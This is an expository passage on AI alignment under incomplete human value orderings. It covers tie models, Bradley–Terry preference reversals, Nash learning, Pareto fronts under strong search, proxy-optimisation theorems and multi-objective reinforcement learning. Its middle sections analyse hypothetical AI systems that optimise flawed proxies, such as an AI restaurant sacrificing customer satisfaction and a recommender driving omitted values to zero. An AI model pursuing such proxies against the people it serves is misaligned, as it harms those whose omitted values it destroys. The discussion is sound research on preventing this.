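An obvious remedy is to let annotators answer that neither output is better. Statisticians have had models for this since the 1960s. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that judges can't perceive small differences. In their model, an output has to overcome a threshold α to win:

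P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y) − α)).

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both outputs' chances of winning from one. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together.

This is right if the two outputs are equally good, but wrong if the value ordering leaves a gap between them. If annotators press "tie" for B against A+ and for B against A, training pulls A+ and A towards the same point even though everyone prefers A+. Suppose α is about 1.1, so that equally good outputs tie half the time. Suppose also that A+ again beats A 99% of the time and that annotators always call B tied with each of them. The best fit then puts A+ 0.88 points above B, up from 0.74 when people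 picked at random. It predicts that A+ beats B 45% of the time, ties 43% and loses 12%.

With a suitable threshold, the model would fit these three options better. If A+ is one and a half thresholds above A and B is halfway between them, B is too close to both to be ranked against either, but A+ still clearly beats A. The model then treats a conflict between deaths and evenness as a failure to perceive a small difference in value. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish the two, reserving "proper" incomparability for people with several utility functions.

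Adding B+, worth (21, 61), shows that no single score with a threshold can represent the gaps. A+ must lead A, and B+ must lead B, each by more than the threshold, so these two leads add up to more than twice the threshold. The pairs A+ and B, and B+ and A, are gaps, so A+ can lead B, and B+ can lead A, by at most the threshold each. Those two leads add up to at most twice the threshold. This is a contradiction, because both totals equal the scores of A+ and B+ minus the scores of A and B.

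*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds both tie models to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, though the language model's probabilities still imply a score for every output. Ordinary DPO needs a winner in each pair, and developers often discard pairs that are too close, as Meta did for Llama 3. Adding close pairs to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. The versions with ties avoided this loss, and the extra pairs kept the trained model closer to the original.

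However, Chen and colleagues used scores to choose the ties in these experiments rather than having annotators mark them. They picked the pairs of translations whose automatic quality scores differed least and the pairs of summaries that an already trained model scored most similarly. Two answers with very different strengths would count as a tie only if their total scores happened to match, so the results apply to nearly equal answers, not to gaps in the value ordering.

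In Flanigan and Si's simulations, learners that received only "undecided" performed almost the same as learners that received separate reports of conflict and indifference, which complicates the case against a single "undecided" button. Both did far better than learners given forced choices. With a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03% when the person could report it, 1.2% when they had to choose, and 1.8% when the learner discarded undecided answers. A report of indecision is informative because it rules out any weights that would have made the choice easy.

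The effect of the button therefore depends on how the learner interprets it. The learner in the simulations knows the five features and treats "undecided" as evidence about the weights, whereas a tie model treats it as evidence that two scores are equal. The simulations also assume that people report indecision accurately, but real annotators might press the button to save effort.

### Scores that overrule everyone

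So far, the learned scores have added and weakened preferences, but they have kept A+ above A whenever annotators compared the two. Even this ordering can fail when a reward model calculates its scores from features. Halpern and colleagues recount a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a wide family of training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

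The liver rules give such a case. Suppose the score must be a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, and the options are A+, A, B and E, where E is the rule worth (200, 0). Of the annotators, 60% care mainly about deaths and rank the options E, A+, A, B. The other 40% care mainly about evenness and rank them B, A+, A, E. Everyone prefers A+ to A, and each person's whole ranking can be reproduced by some pair of positive weights. If annotators compare every pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives u₁ a weight of about 0.0016 and u₂ about −0.0054. An extra point on both functions then lowers the score, so A ranks above A+.

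The negative weight comes from the votes on the other pairs. The same 60% of voters win each one, whether the winning option gains 40 points on u₁ or 180. A positive weight on u₁ would predict much more lopsided votes for the larger gains. The winning option's losses on u₂ vary less, from 20 to 60 points, so a negative weight on u₂, which counts a loss of evenness as an advantage, fits the constant 60:40 split better. The vote on A+ and A pushes the weight up, but the two options differ so little that it hardly affects the result.

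The reversal is tiny, since the model predicts that A+ beats A 49.9% of the time. But a system that picks the option with the highest score will still choose A over A+. Such a ranking doesn't complete the ordering the annotators share, because it reverses the only comparison they all make.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that Ge and colleagues' proof contains a wrong value but can be corrected. They also describe a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that replacing weighted sums with polynomials of limited degree doesn't remove the failure. Sampling comparisons evenly across all directions in feature space does make the scores respect unanimous preferences again, though they can still go against a majority.

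Nasipuri and colleagues try a repair that adds a separate small adjustment to each output's weighted sum. In our example, a tiny bonus for A+ would put it back above A. They show that these adjustments can always enforce unanimous preferences, and can enforce majority preferences except where these form a cycle. But a new output has no adjustment, so only the weighted sum can score it. They therefore also choose the weights to violate as few of these preferences as possible. On one dataset from real annotators, this reduced violations by 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

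These theorems apply most directly to models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features as well, which gives the model more flexibility to keep A+ above A. This flexibility doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, but an engineer can check with little effort by comparing the model's scores with pairs on which all annotators agreed.

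### Keeping several scores, or none

A learner can keep a probability distribution over weights instead of one best estimate, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations. Early on, the distribution might give B a 45% chance of beating A+. As answers accumulate, it narrows around one set of weights, because the method assumes that a single set is correct. This suits gaps that come from ignorance, but if people's values really leave A+ and B unranked, the narrowing distribution still gradually closes the gap.

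Learning several utility functions avoids this, because u₁ and u₂ can become more precise and still conflict. Benavoli and colleagues ran a small test of this approach with simulated people who could select more than one option. Data from annotators who had to name a single winner don't show when they would have selected more than one.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly, in words or through structured questions, and using comparisons only to learn how much each priority matters. Someone could then say that regions should fare equally, a priority that their judgments of single cases might never reveal. They leave testing this to future work.

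Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It trains a model to win comparisons against any rival model, using the share of people who prefer one output to another. For a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs, and with no penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, a way of randomising over outputs such that no alternative would beat it on average.

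This method handles the example surprisingly well. Given the annotators' answers about A+, A and B, every lottery over A+ and B is maximal, and no lottery that includes A is. More generally, if people reliably choose better options and choose with equal probability between options the ordering leaves unranked, the maximal lotteries over any finite menu are exactly the lotteries over undominated options. The method therefore excludes the options the target rules out and adds no ranking among the rest. Training still has to end with one of these lotteries, and the starting model or the algorithm will determine which.

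A theoretical argument also supports the method when people do have utilities and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues describe results on the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. When people's choices closely follow their utilities, the limit on this ratio for Nash learning is about half the ratio that ordinary reward learning can reach, and no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio.

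But the good behaviour in the example depends on exact 50:50 splits. If, by chance, 51% of annotators pick A+ over B, the only maximal lottery is always to choose A+. If B gets 51% against both A+ and A, the method always chooses B.

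## Whether strong optimisation seeks out the gaps

In Nash learning, a 51% majority for B made the trained system choose B every time. Such accidents matter more when they settle more of an agent's choices, which may happen as the agent searches harder. A search discards the options that the target ranks below others and keeps those that the target leaves unranked. It can also turn a small change in the weights into a large change in the outcome, and it can find outcomes so unfamiliar that people have no preference about them.

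### What remains after a search

Suppose an agent searches a list of liver rules whose scores on k utility functions are independent. One rule is better than another if it scores higher on all k functions, which happens with probability 2^−k. The reverse is equally likely, so the target ranks a random pair with probability 2^(1−k), which is one half when k = 2. But once the agent has discarded every dominated rule, the target ranks no pair of the remaining rules, and only the completion can decide between them.

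*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives a formula for the expected number of remaining rules, which depends on k. A rule remains if none of the other n − 1 rules beats it on every function. Averaging the probability of this over all possible scores, then multiplying by n, gives the expected number. For long lists it is roughly (ln n)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. The table gives the exact averages for 1,000 rules, rounded.

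| Utility functions | Random pairs that the target ranks | Undominated rules out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 7 |
| 3 | 25% | 29 |
| 5 | 6% | 157 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 765 |

With 20 functions, on average fewer than one of the 1,000 rules is dominated. Ilienko and Jin prove that this threshold is about 2.9 ln n functions for a list of n rules, so doubling the list raises it by only two functions. A search can therefore discard very little when its target has many independent values.

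With only two functions, a million rules leave about 14 undominated, so the target eliminates nearly all of them before the completion matters. This depends on the scores being independent. According to *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (2018), the number of undominated points grows like ln n if the points fill a square, but like √n if they fill a disc. For a disc, going from a thousand rules to a million multiplies the number by about 32, instead of two. Liver policy is probably closer to the disc, because a rule that does extremely well on deaths tends to do worse on evenness.

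These counts don't show how much the remaining rules differ. If 1,000 rules have independent scores between 0 and 100 on two functions, the rule with the highest sum is on average only about four points short of the maximum of 200. People who care about either value would be happy with that rule. The completion matters more when no rule comes close to the best on both.

### Small changes in weight

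The shape of the frontier, the outer edge of the attainable scores, determines how much a small change in weight matters. The table compares three shapes in which no score is below zero.

| Attainable scores (a, b) | Choice with weight 0.51 on u₁ | Choice with weight 0.49 on u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a + b at most 80 | (80, 0) | (0, 80) |
| a² + b² at most 100² | (72, 69) | (69, 72) |
| a and b each at most 60 | (60, 60) | (60, 60) |

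On the straight frontier, changing the weight by 0.02 moves the agent from one extreme to the other. Gaining a point of u₁ always means losing one point of u₂, so as soon as u₁ has the larger weight, the agent keeps trading until no u₂ is left. On the circular frontier, each further point of u₁ means losing more u₂ than the last, so the agent stops near the middle. In the third case, one option is best on both functions, so the weights don't matter. A frontier that curves inwards also produces a jump. With the four options, for example, the choice switches from B to A+ when the weight on u₁ passes 0.4875.

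The jump does not show up in the agent's own score. On the straight frontier, the winning rule scores 0.51 × 80 = 40.8 before and after it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. A small change in the reward changes the value of each action only slightly, but it can change which action the agent takes if several are nearly tied for best.

Developers sometimes exploit this. Xu describes "tie-breaker" rewards, such as a small penalty for verbosity, that steer a language model's choice between answers of nearly equal value. That is harmless if the answers really are about equally good. But at a weight of exactly 0.5, every rule on the straight frontier scores 40, even though the rules avert different numbers of deaths. If engineers add a hundredth of a point for rules that need less paperwork, that bonus will determine which rule is chosen.

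Knowing more about people's exchange rates doesn't always help. Suppose everyone agrees that the weight on u₁ should be between 0.4 and 0.6. On the circular frontier, this leaves gaps only between rules from about (55, 83) to (83, 55), and anything more extreme is definitely worse than one of these. On the straight frontier, every pair remains unranked, including (80, 0) and (0, 80), because each is better at one end of the range.

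Small mistakes can have large effects too. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a reward function gives a little credit for reaching an intermediate goal, and the best policy under that reward is to stay there instead of going on to the final goal. This is an error because the target ranks the final goal higher, whereas the jump from (80, 0) to (0, 80) does not contradict a target that leaves the two unranked.

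### Outcomes nobody has considered

The people who compared liver rules presumably had rules like A and B in mind. A long search might find a rule that makes patients move to cities with many donors, and a reward model will give that rule a score even if the people who made the comparisons never thought about whether making patients move is fair.

That score is an extrapolation. Suppose one reward model adds u₁ and u₂, and another does the same but counts u₁ only up to 61. Both give the same scores to all four options, but the first gives the rule E, worth (200, 0), a score of 200 and ranks it above all four, while the second gives it 61 and ranks it below them. A search is also more likely to select rules that a model overrates than rules that it underrates, because it selects for high scores.

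*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts that don't specify what to do in every situation. When a contract doesn't cover a case, people can turn to the legal and social structure around it, whereas a reward model by itself only returns a number. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to do something similar to what people do with contracts.

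If people who understood E still couldn't rank it against B, then E falls into a gap, which the first model has filled. If they would immediately reject E, the model has made a mistake. An agent can't use the score to tell these cases apart, so it has little reason to think that any ranking of an outcome is acceptable just because nobody has ranked it.

### Leaving out a value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about agents whose goals omit some of what people care about. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, each with a lower bound, and their utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. Raising any attribute uses more of a fixed supply of resources, which limits the possible states of the world. The agent maximises a continuous proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

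They first show that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

This isn't always bad for people, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every level of utility, the states that are within budget and have at least that much utility must form a compact set, which roughly means that nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without either exceeding the budget or falling below that level. The condition holds exactly when every proxy that omits an attribute can do unlimited damage, meaning that for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves people at or below that level if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

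Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

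In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because lower bounds may prevent the damage. In his example, people care about x + y, and a state is possible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximising x alone leads to about (4.25, 0), which is worse than a starting state of (3, 3) but better than one of (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

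Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound and every possible state in which that attribute falls to its bound is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, the first result implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

Ignoring a value is an error because giving it zero weight can lose a strict preference, as we saw earlier. But correcting this error may barely change the outcome. If we give u₂ a weight of 0.01, the ranking preserves every strict preference, yet the agent still chooses (80, 0) on the straight frontier and about (100, 1) on the circular one.

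### Including every value but trading them off differently

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that pass some test of similarity to human values. It calls a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough drives human value to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

Two of their results concern errors rather than gaps, because the outcomes involved are ones people definitely rank last. If there are finitely many possible states and people consider none of them perfect, a test that allows the proxy to be wrong about even one state can let a catastrophic proxy through. In their example, two trains approach a junction, and the proxy agrees with people about three settings of the switches but gives its highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash. If the possible states form a continuous, bounded space,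 any test that allows even slight disagreement will let some catastrophic proxy through. This proxy follows human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state.

The remaining result, which is closer to the subject of completion, concerns "tradeoff proxies". These rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one for another at different rates than people would. If the attainable scores are bounded, then for any point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy ranks it above every other attainable point. So optimising some tradeoff proxy is sure to bring human value down to a given level or lower exactly when some point on the frontier has a value that low. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant with an objective that increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice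 satisfaction completely.

For a target like the one in the four-option example, every tradeoff proxy is an order-preserving completion. We saw that every undominated option in a finite menu comes first under some such completion, and the theorem therefore extends this result to continuous frontiers. Cross and colleagues can call some points on the frontier bad because they assume a single human value function that settles every trade-off. If people value the sum of u₁ and u₂, the middle of the circular frontier is worth 141 and each end is worth 100, so a proxy that leads to an end loses 41 points. Neither end is worse than the middle if people have no exchange rate between u₁ and u₂.

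Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The shape of the frontier gives some idea of the risk. If we draw the weight on u₁ at random between 0 and 1, one of the two scores falls below 20 about a third of the time on the circular frontier and almost always on the straight one.

### When landing in a gap is no loss

Defenders of the permissive view can argue that strong optimisation helps their case, since a more thorough search is less likely to miss a better option. If the target really doesn't rank (80, 0) against (0, 80), switching between them loses nothing, however different they are. The theorems about harm don't refute this, because they assume that people rank the outcomes.

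This reply works if people would still find the options unranked after careful thought, and if the scores include everything they care about. These conditions are easiest to meet for moderate options. Most people could accept either (72, 69) or (69, 72), but fewer would be indifferent to a policy that ignored evenness.

Actual Balance helps show where the reply fails. The old liver rule is worth (10, 10). Under the standard in the four-option example, (100, 0) isn't worse than the old rule, because it averts more deaths. But people might think that no number of averted deaths could justify abandoning some regions completely, in which case an agent that chose (100, 0) would have made things worse. These people could still be unable to rank A and B, since Neth points out that his condition doesn't require a complete ordering. People often have firm views about extremes even when they can't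 compare moderate options, and a strong search tends to find extremes unless the frontier curves outwards.

The reply also leaves open who should decide. On the straight frontier, a transport company that can lower the weight on u₁ from 0.51 to 0.49 chooses the whole national policy. With a weaker search that found only (42, 38) and (38, 42), the same change would move each score by four points. So even if the result is permissible, critics have more reason to object to the company's influence when the search is strong.

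### What limits on optimisation achieve

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy can be safe if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its current level. If the agent starts from the old rule and holds evenness at 10, the circular frontier lets it reach about (99.5, 10), which is better than the old rule on any view. The limit therefore prevents the agent from trading a loss in one value for a gain in another, and such trades are how it gets from the old rule into a gap. But (99.5, 10) still has a gap with (70, 70), which the agent never considers. Neth adds that designers often omit attributes because they can't measure them, which makes them hard to hold fixed.

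People can also update the proxy as the agent works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. They prove that if people keep telling the agent to trade between the most and the least sensitive attributes, holding the others fixed, the agent reaches the best possible state. The proof also assumes that utility and cost are smooth and have no misleading local peaks.

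This method needs exchange rates between the attributes. If people accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, they agree on which attribute is more sensitive only while the agent is outside the stretch from (55, 83) to (83, 55). They can guide it to that stretch, but they can't tell it where to go within it.

A simpler rule is to stop when things get worse. Neth calls this "chill optimization" and notes that people may not be able to tell in time, or may blame the wrong cause. The rule can catch an agent abandoning whole regions. But an agent that moves from one unranked rule to another never makes things definitely worse, so the rule never gives people a reason to stop it.

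Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which adds randomness by giving a bonus for varied behaviour, removes the sudden jumps in outcome as the weights change. With a moderate bonus, an agent choosing between (80, 0) and (0, 80) might pick (80, 0) 54% of the time at a weight of 0.51 and 46% of the time at 0.49. Without the bonus, those figures would be 100% and 0%. But at equal weights, the same bonus would make the agent choose A from the four options about 27% of the time, even though A+ is available and better.

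Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from a top fraction of the options. If a proxy wrongly ranks one disastrous rule first out of 1,000, an agent that draws evenly from the top 5% will choose it only 2% of the time. This protects well against an isolated error but handles gaps wastefully. With two independent functions, only about seven of the 1,000 rules are undominated, so at least 85% of the draws will pick a rule that is worse than another on the list. The agent could discard the dominated rules first, but it would then lose much of the protection, because an overrated disastrous rule could be among the seven left.

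## Computing all the trade-offs first and choosing later

Quantilizers and the other limits on optimisation still leave the agent to select one option. Software can instead compute all the worthwhile trade-offs so that people can choose among them afterwards. Bertsimas and colleagues did this for rules for allocating livers by simulating a list of candidate rules. An agent that acts over many steps can behave in too many ways to simulate each one, so computer scientists have developed methods that find the worthwhile ones by learning.

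### Learning from several rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number after each action and learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, it receives one number for each objective. A program that controls a reservoir might get separate rewards for producing electricity, supplying farms and avoiding floods. The value of a policy is therefore a list of numbers, like the scores of A and B.

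*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) criticises the usual alternative, in which engineers combine all the objectives into one reward and adjust it until the agent's behaviour seems acceptable. The engineers see only a few of the possible trade-offs, and they have to guess both what a government wants and how the reward will affect the agent. For instance, doubling the weight on electricity won't necessarily double the output.

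This approach looks for a set of policies that contains everything people might reasonably want. The Pareto front consists of all the undominated policies. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every utility function people might have, and a convex coverage set does this for every weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose A, B and D are the only policies available. All three are on the Pareto front, but the convex coverage set contains only A and B, because no weighting makes D the best policy.

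Hayes and colleagues note that if an agent can choose between policies at random, the convex coverage set is enough to construct a policy for any utility function that rises with every objective. But this assumes that people judge a mixture by its average scores. Someone who cares about each actual outcome may prefer D to a coin toss between A and B, and a designer who computes only the convex coverage set has ruled out D before anyone sees the list. Hayes and colleagues give medical treatment as a case where individual outcomes matter, and think patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

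### Optimistic Linear Support

Optimistic Linear Support finds a convex coverage set by solving a series of ordinary single-reward problems. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with neural networks. The algorithm starts by putting all the weight on one objective at a time, which finds A for u₁ and B for u₂.

Next, the algorithm finds the weight at which the best policy found so far changes, called a corner weight. A and B tie at 0.5, where each scores 40. Suppose training at this weight produces a new policy, M, worth (45, 45). M ties with B at 0.375 and with A at 0.625, so the algorithm tests those weights next. If neither test produces a better policy, it stops and returns A, B and M.

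| Run | Weight on u₁ | Best known score | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | M |
| 4 | 0.375 | 45 | 48.75 | No improvement |
| 5 | 0.625 | 45 | 48.75 | No improvement |

The "highest possible score" comes from a geometric argument. As the weight changes, each policy's score follows a straight line. The best attainable score at each weight is the highest of these lines, so its graph is convex and can't rise above a straight line drawn between two points on it. The best scores at weights 0 and 1 are both 60, so the best score at 0.5 is at most 60. After the algorithm finds M, the best score at 0.375 is at most 48.75 by the same argument. A designer who doesn't mind missing gains of less than four points could stop after these three runs.

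The algorithm needs to test only corners because, between two neighbouring corners, the best known score follows a straight line while the best attainable score is convex, so the difference between the two scores is largest at one of the corners. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this theorem to Diederik Roijers. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses the finite number of corners to prove that a related algorithm eventually stops, at least when the agent has finitely many states and actions.

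If D were available instead of M, the third run would find only A or B again, and the algorithm would stop without reporting D. Mossalam and colleagues avoided such cases when they tested their method on a game in which a submarine trades a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. They changed the treasures' values so that the most efficient route to each one belonged to the convex coverage set.

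With neural networks, the guarantee becomes an estimate, because nobody knows whether training has found the best policy for a given weight. Researchers still use the method on practical problems. For example, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies it to controlling electricity networks.

### One language model for many weights

Training a separate language model for each weight takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for ways to share the work. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) compared several methods on Llama 2, an older seven-billion-parameter model, using one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

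| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each of 11 weights | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

Rewarded soups train one model per objective and then average the models' parameters. For a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, each parameter is 80% of its value in the harmless model plus 20% of its value in the helpful one. Averaging takes little compute, but the averaged model is not guaranteed to be the best one for that weight. *VC-Soup* (2026) reports that merging models trained on inconsistent values causes interference and makes the result worse.

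MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, trains a single weight-conditioned policy, which takes the weights as input through a prompt instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training rewards the model according to the same weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals when someone asked which ones they could hunt for fun. With equal weights, it also recommended checking local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

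A single model can still perform poorly at some weights. When Lee and colleagues trained mostly on balanced weights, the model covered the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well, but its behaviour barely changed when trading humour against helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore shifts training towards the weights where the current model performs worst. It had the best average hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they tested.

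Hypervolume is a common measure of how much of the range a set of policies covers. With two objectives, it is the area of all score pairs that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from some baseline. This measure can mislead. With a baseline of (0, 0), M alone covers an area of 2,025, while A and B together cover 2,000, but if every weight is equally likely, the better of A and B at each weight scores 50 on average, and M scores 45. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) similarly warns that a varied set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume. Lee and colleagues also measured results at the worst-served weight, where MAESTRO did best on both pairs they tested.

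### More objectives, more models

The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. The table shows how many there are when weights vary in steps of a tenth, and the estimated cost of training a model for each, assuming every run costs the same as in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

| Objectives | Weightings | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 |
| 3 | 66 | 610 |
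| 5 | 1,001 | 9,300 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 856,000 |

Most of these runs would be redundant, because one model can be nearly optimal for many weightings. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, PALM, that finds a small portfolio of models containing a nearly optimal one for every weighting. PALM trains a new model only where the existing ones might not be nearly optimal, which it determines partly with the same convexity argument as Optimistic Linear Support. It then removes models it doesn't need. In an experiment with four objectives, the algorithm considered 14,911 weightings, trained 11 or 12 models and kept five.

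Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the portfolio's size, but it grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If each person cares mainly about a few objectives, the limit grows only polynomially with the total number available. They used four objectives from a list of 19, and their portfolios did only moderately worse when tested on weightings of all 19.

However, "nearly optimal" refers to the weighted score, and policies with similar scores can lead to very different outcomes. M's weighted score is never more than five points above the better of A's and B's. If a designer accepts losses of up to five points, either A or B is good enough at every weight, and the algorithm can drop M. Someone who wanted M would have to give up 25 points on one of the functions. If the target leaves M unranked against A and B, it gives no reason to remove M from the list.

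### What people still have to decide

Someone still has to choose a policy from the computed set, but they can do so by comparing results, which is often easier than choosing a weight. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In one of their examples, a model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as a model with all its weight on one objective.

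Policymakers who choose M from the list don't have to believe in an exact exchange rate, since M is best for any weight from 0.375 to 0.625. But if software records their choice as a weight of 0.5 and uses that weight for later decisions, it will also fill other gaps in their value ordering, as the hiring system did when it learned from the committee.

Somebody also has to choose the objectives, and that choice determines which policies the policymakers see. A+ is better than A on deaths and evenness, so A is not on the Pareto front when both are available. But if A requires fewer flights, adding the cost of transport as a third objective puts A back on the front. Adding objectives until nobody complains is not a good solution, because a search with many independent objectives discards very few policies.

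The scales of the objectives also affect what the weights mean. Suppose policymakers set the weight on u₁ with a slider, and in the original units the middle of the slider selects M. If we multiply u₁ by ten, the middle selects A, and M is selected only at weights between about 6% and 14%. People who leave the slider in the middle because it looks neutral are accepting an exchange rate that somebody else chose. MAESTRO has a similar weakness. It adjusts for scale when choosing which weights to use in training, but it trains the model on the original rewards, so what "50% harmless" means depends on how the reward models happen to score answers.

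### Trivial and hard trade-offs

Wang raises a more basic objection, which he calls the Identification Problem. A Pareto method can't rank two options when each is better on some objective, so it treats the easy choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake like a hard one. It also doesn't distinguish a gap in the ordering from a tie. In Wang's example, a shopper can have three apples and four oranges, or one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are on the Pareto front whether the shopper thinks they are equally good or can't rank them.

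Wang accepts that Pareto methods are meant to rule out bad options, not to make the final choice, but he argues that what engineers usually do next doesn't help. Leaving the Pareto front as it is makes every trade-off on it look alike, and applying a single weighting makes every hard choice disappear.

One reply is to keep several weightings, but only those that the target admits. Suppose people accept any weight on u₁ from 0.4 to 0.6. M then beats both A and B at every admissible weight, so choosing M is easy even though all three are on the front. If people accept any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, the choice is hard because B wins at one end of the range, A wins at the other, and M wins in the middle. The admissible weights also determine whether A and B tie. They are equally good if 0.5 is the only admissible weight, but if the range is 0.4 to 0.6, A is better at some weights and B at others.

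Wang's own proposal, the ensemble of reward models, works this way. Hayes and colleagues also recommend collecting what is known about people's utility functions before computing anything, partly because this makes the set smaller. So the objection is strong against software that uses only the Pareto front, but not against every method that postpones the choice.

Under this reply, people must still say which weights are admissible and why. Engineers who use robust optimisation also work with a range of weights, but according to Wang, they assume that one weight is correct and nobody knows which. The calculation could be identical in both cases, so the software can show that different weights rank the options differently, but not whether more evidence would settle the matter.

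The planning method of Kulkarni and colleagues starts from an ordering that records gaps and ties separately. Computing with several utilities is hard in their games, so they give each outcome a rank instead. Undominated outcomes get rank 0, those that become undominated once rank 0 is removed get rank 1, and so on. For the original four options, A+, B and D get rank 0 and A gets rank 1. These ranks are enough to find the strategies the method looks for, but they put B ahead of A, and equal ranks can mean either a tie or a gap. Software that explains its reasons to people should therefore use the original ordering rather than the ranks.

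### When postponing the choice helps

This approach suits liver policy well. Policymakers have months to compare the results, the choice will stay in force for years, and patients know whom to hold responsible. Hayes and colleagues make a similar case for water management, where a local council or government could choose a policy after seeing how each one would affect farms, flooding and electricity. If its priorities change, it can switch to another policy in the set without training a new one. Frequent switching has drawbacks, however, and as with the liver and kidney rules, two choices that are each acceptable can combine to produce a dominated result.

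Letting each user choose can work when the choice mostly affects that user, such as how much humour they want in an answer. It is harder to defend for harmlessness, because a user who asks how to make a bomb shouldn't be able to set the weight on harmlessness to zero. The developer then has to decide which weights to offer, and that decision needs its own justification.

A self-driving car can't wait for its passengers to choose from a Pareto front before it brakes. Computing the trade-offs can help the people who choose the car's weights, but they still have to choose them in advance.

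Keeping the objectives separate is still useful after a decision has been made. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot knocked over a vase. A robot with a single score might report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, whereas one with separate scores could report that swerving would have saved the vase but made the robot 0.5% more likely to bump into the family dog. Its owner could then check whether the robot had overestimated that risk, or decide that the risk was acceptable and change the weights.
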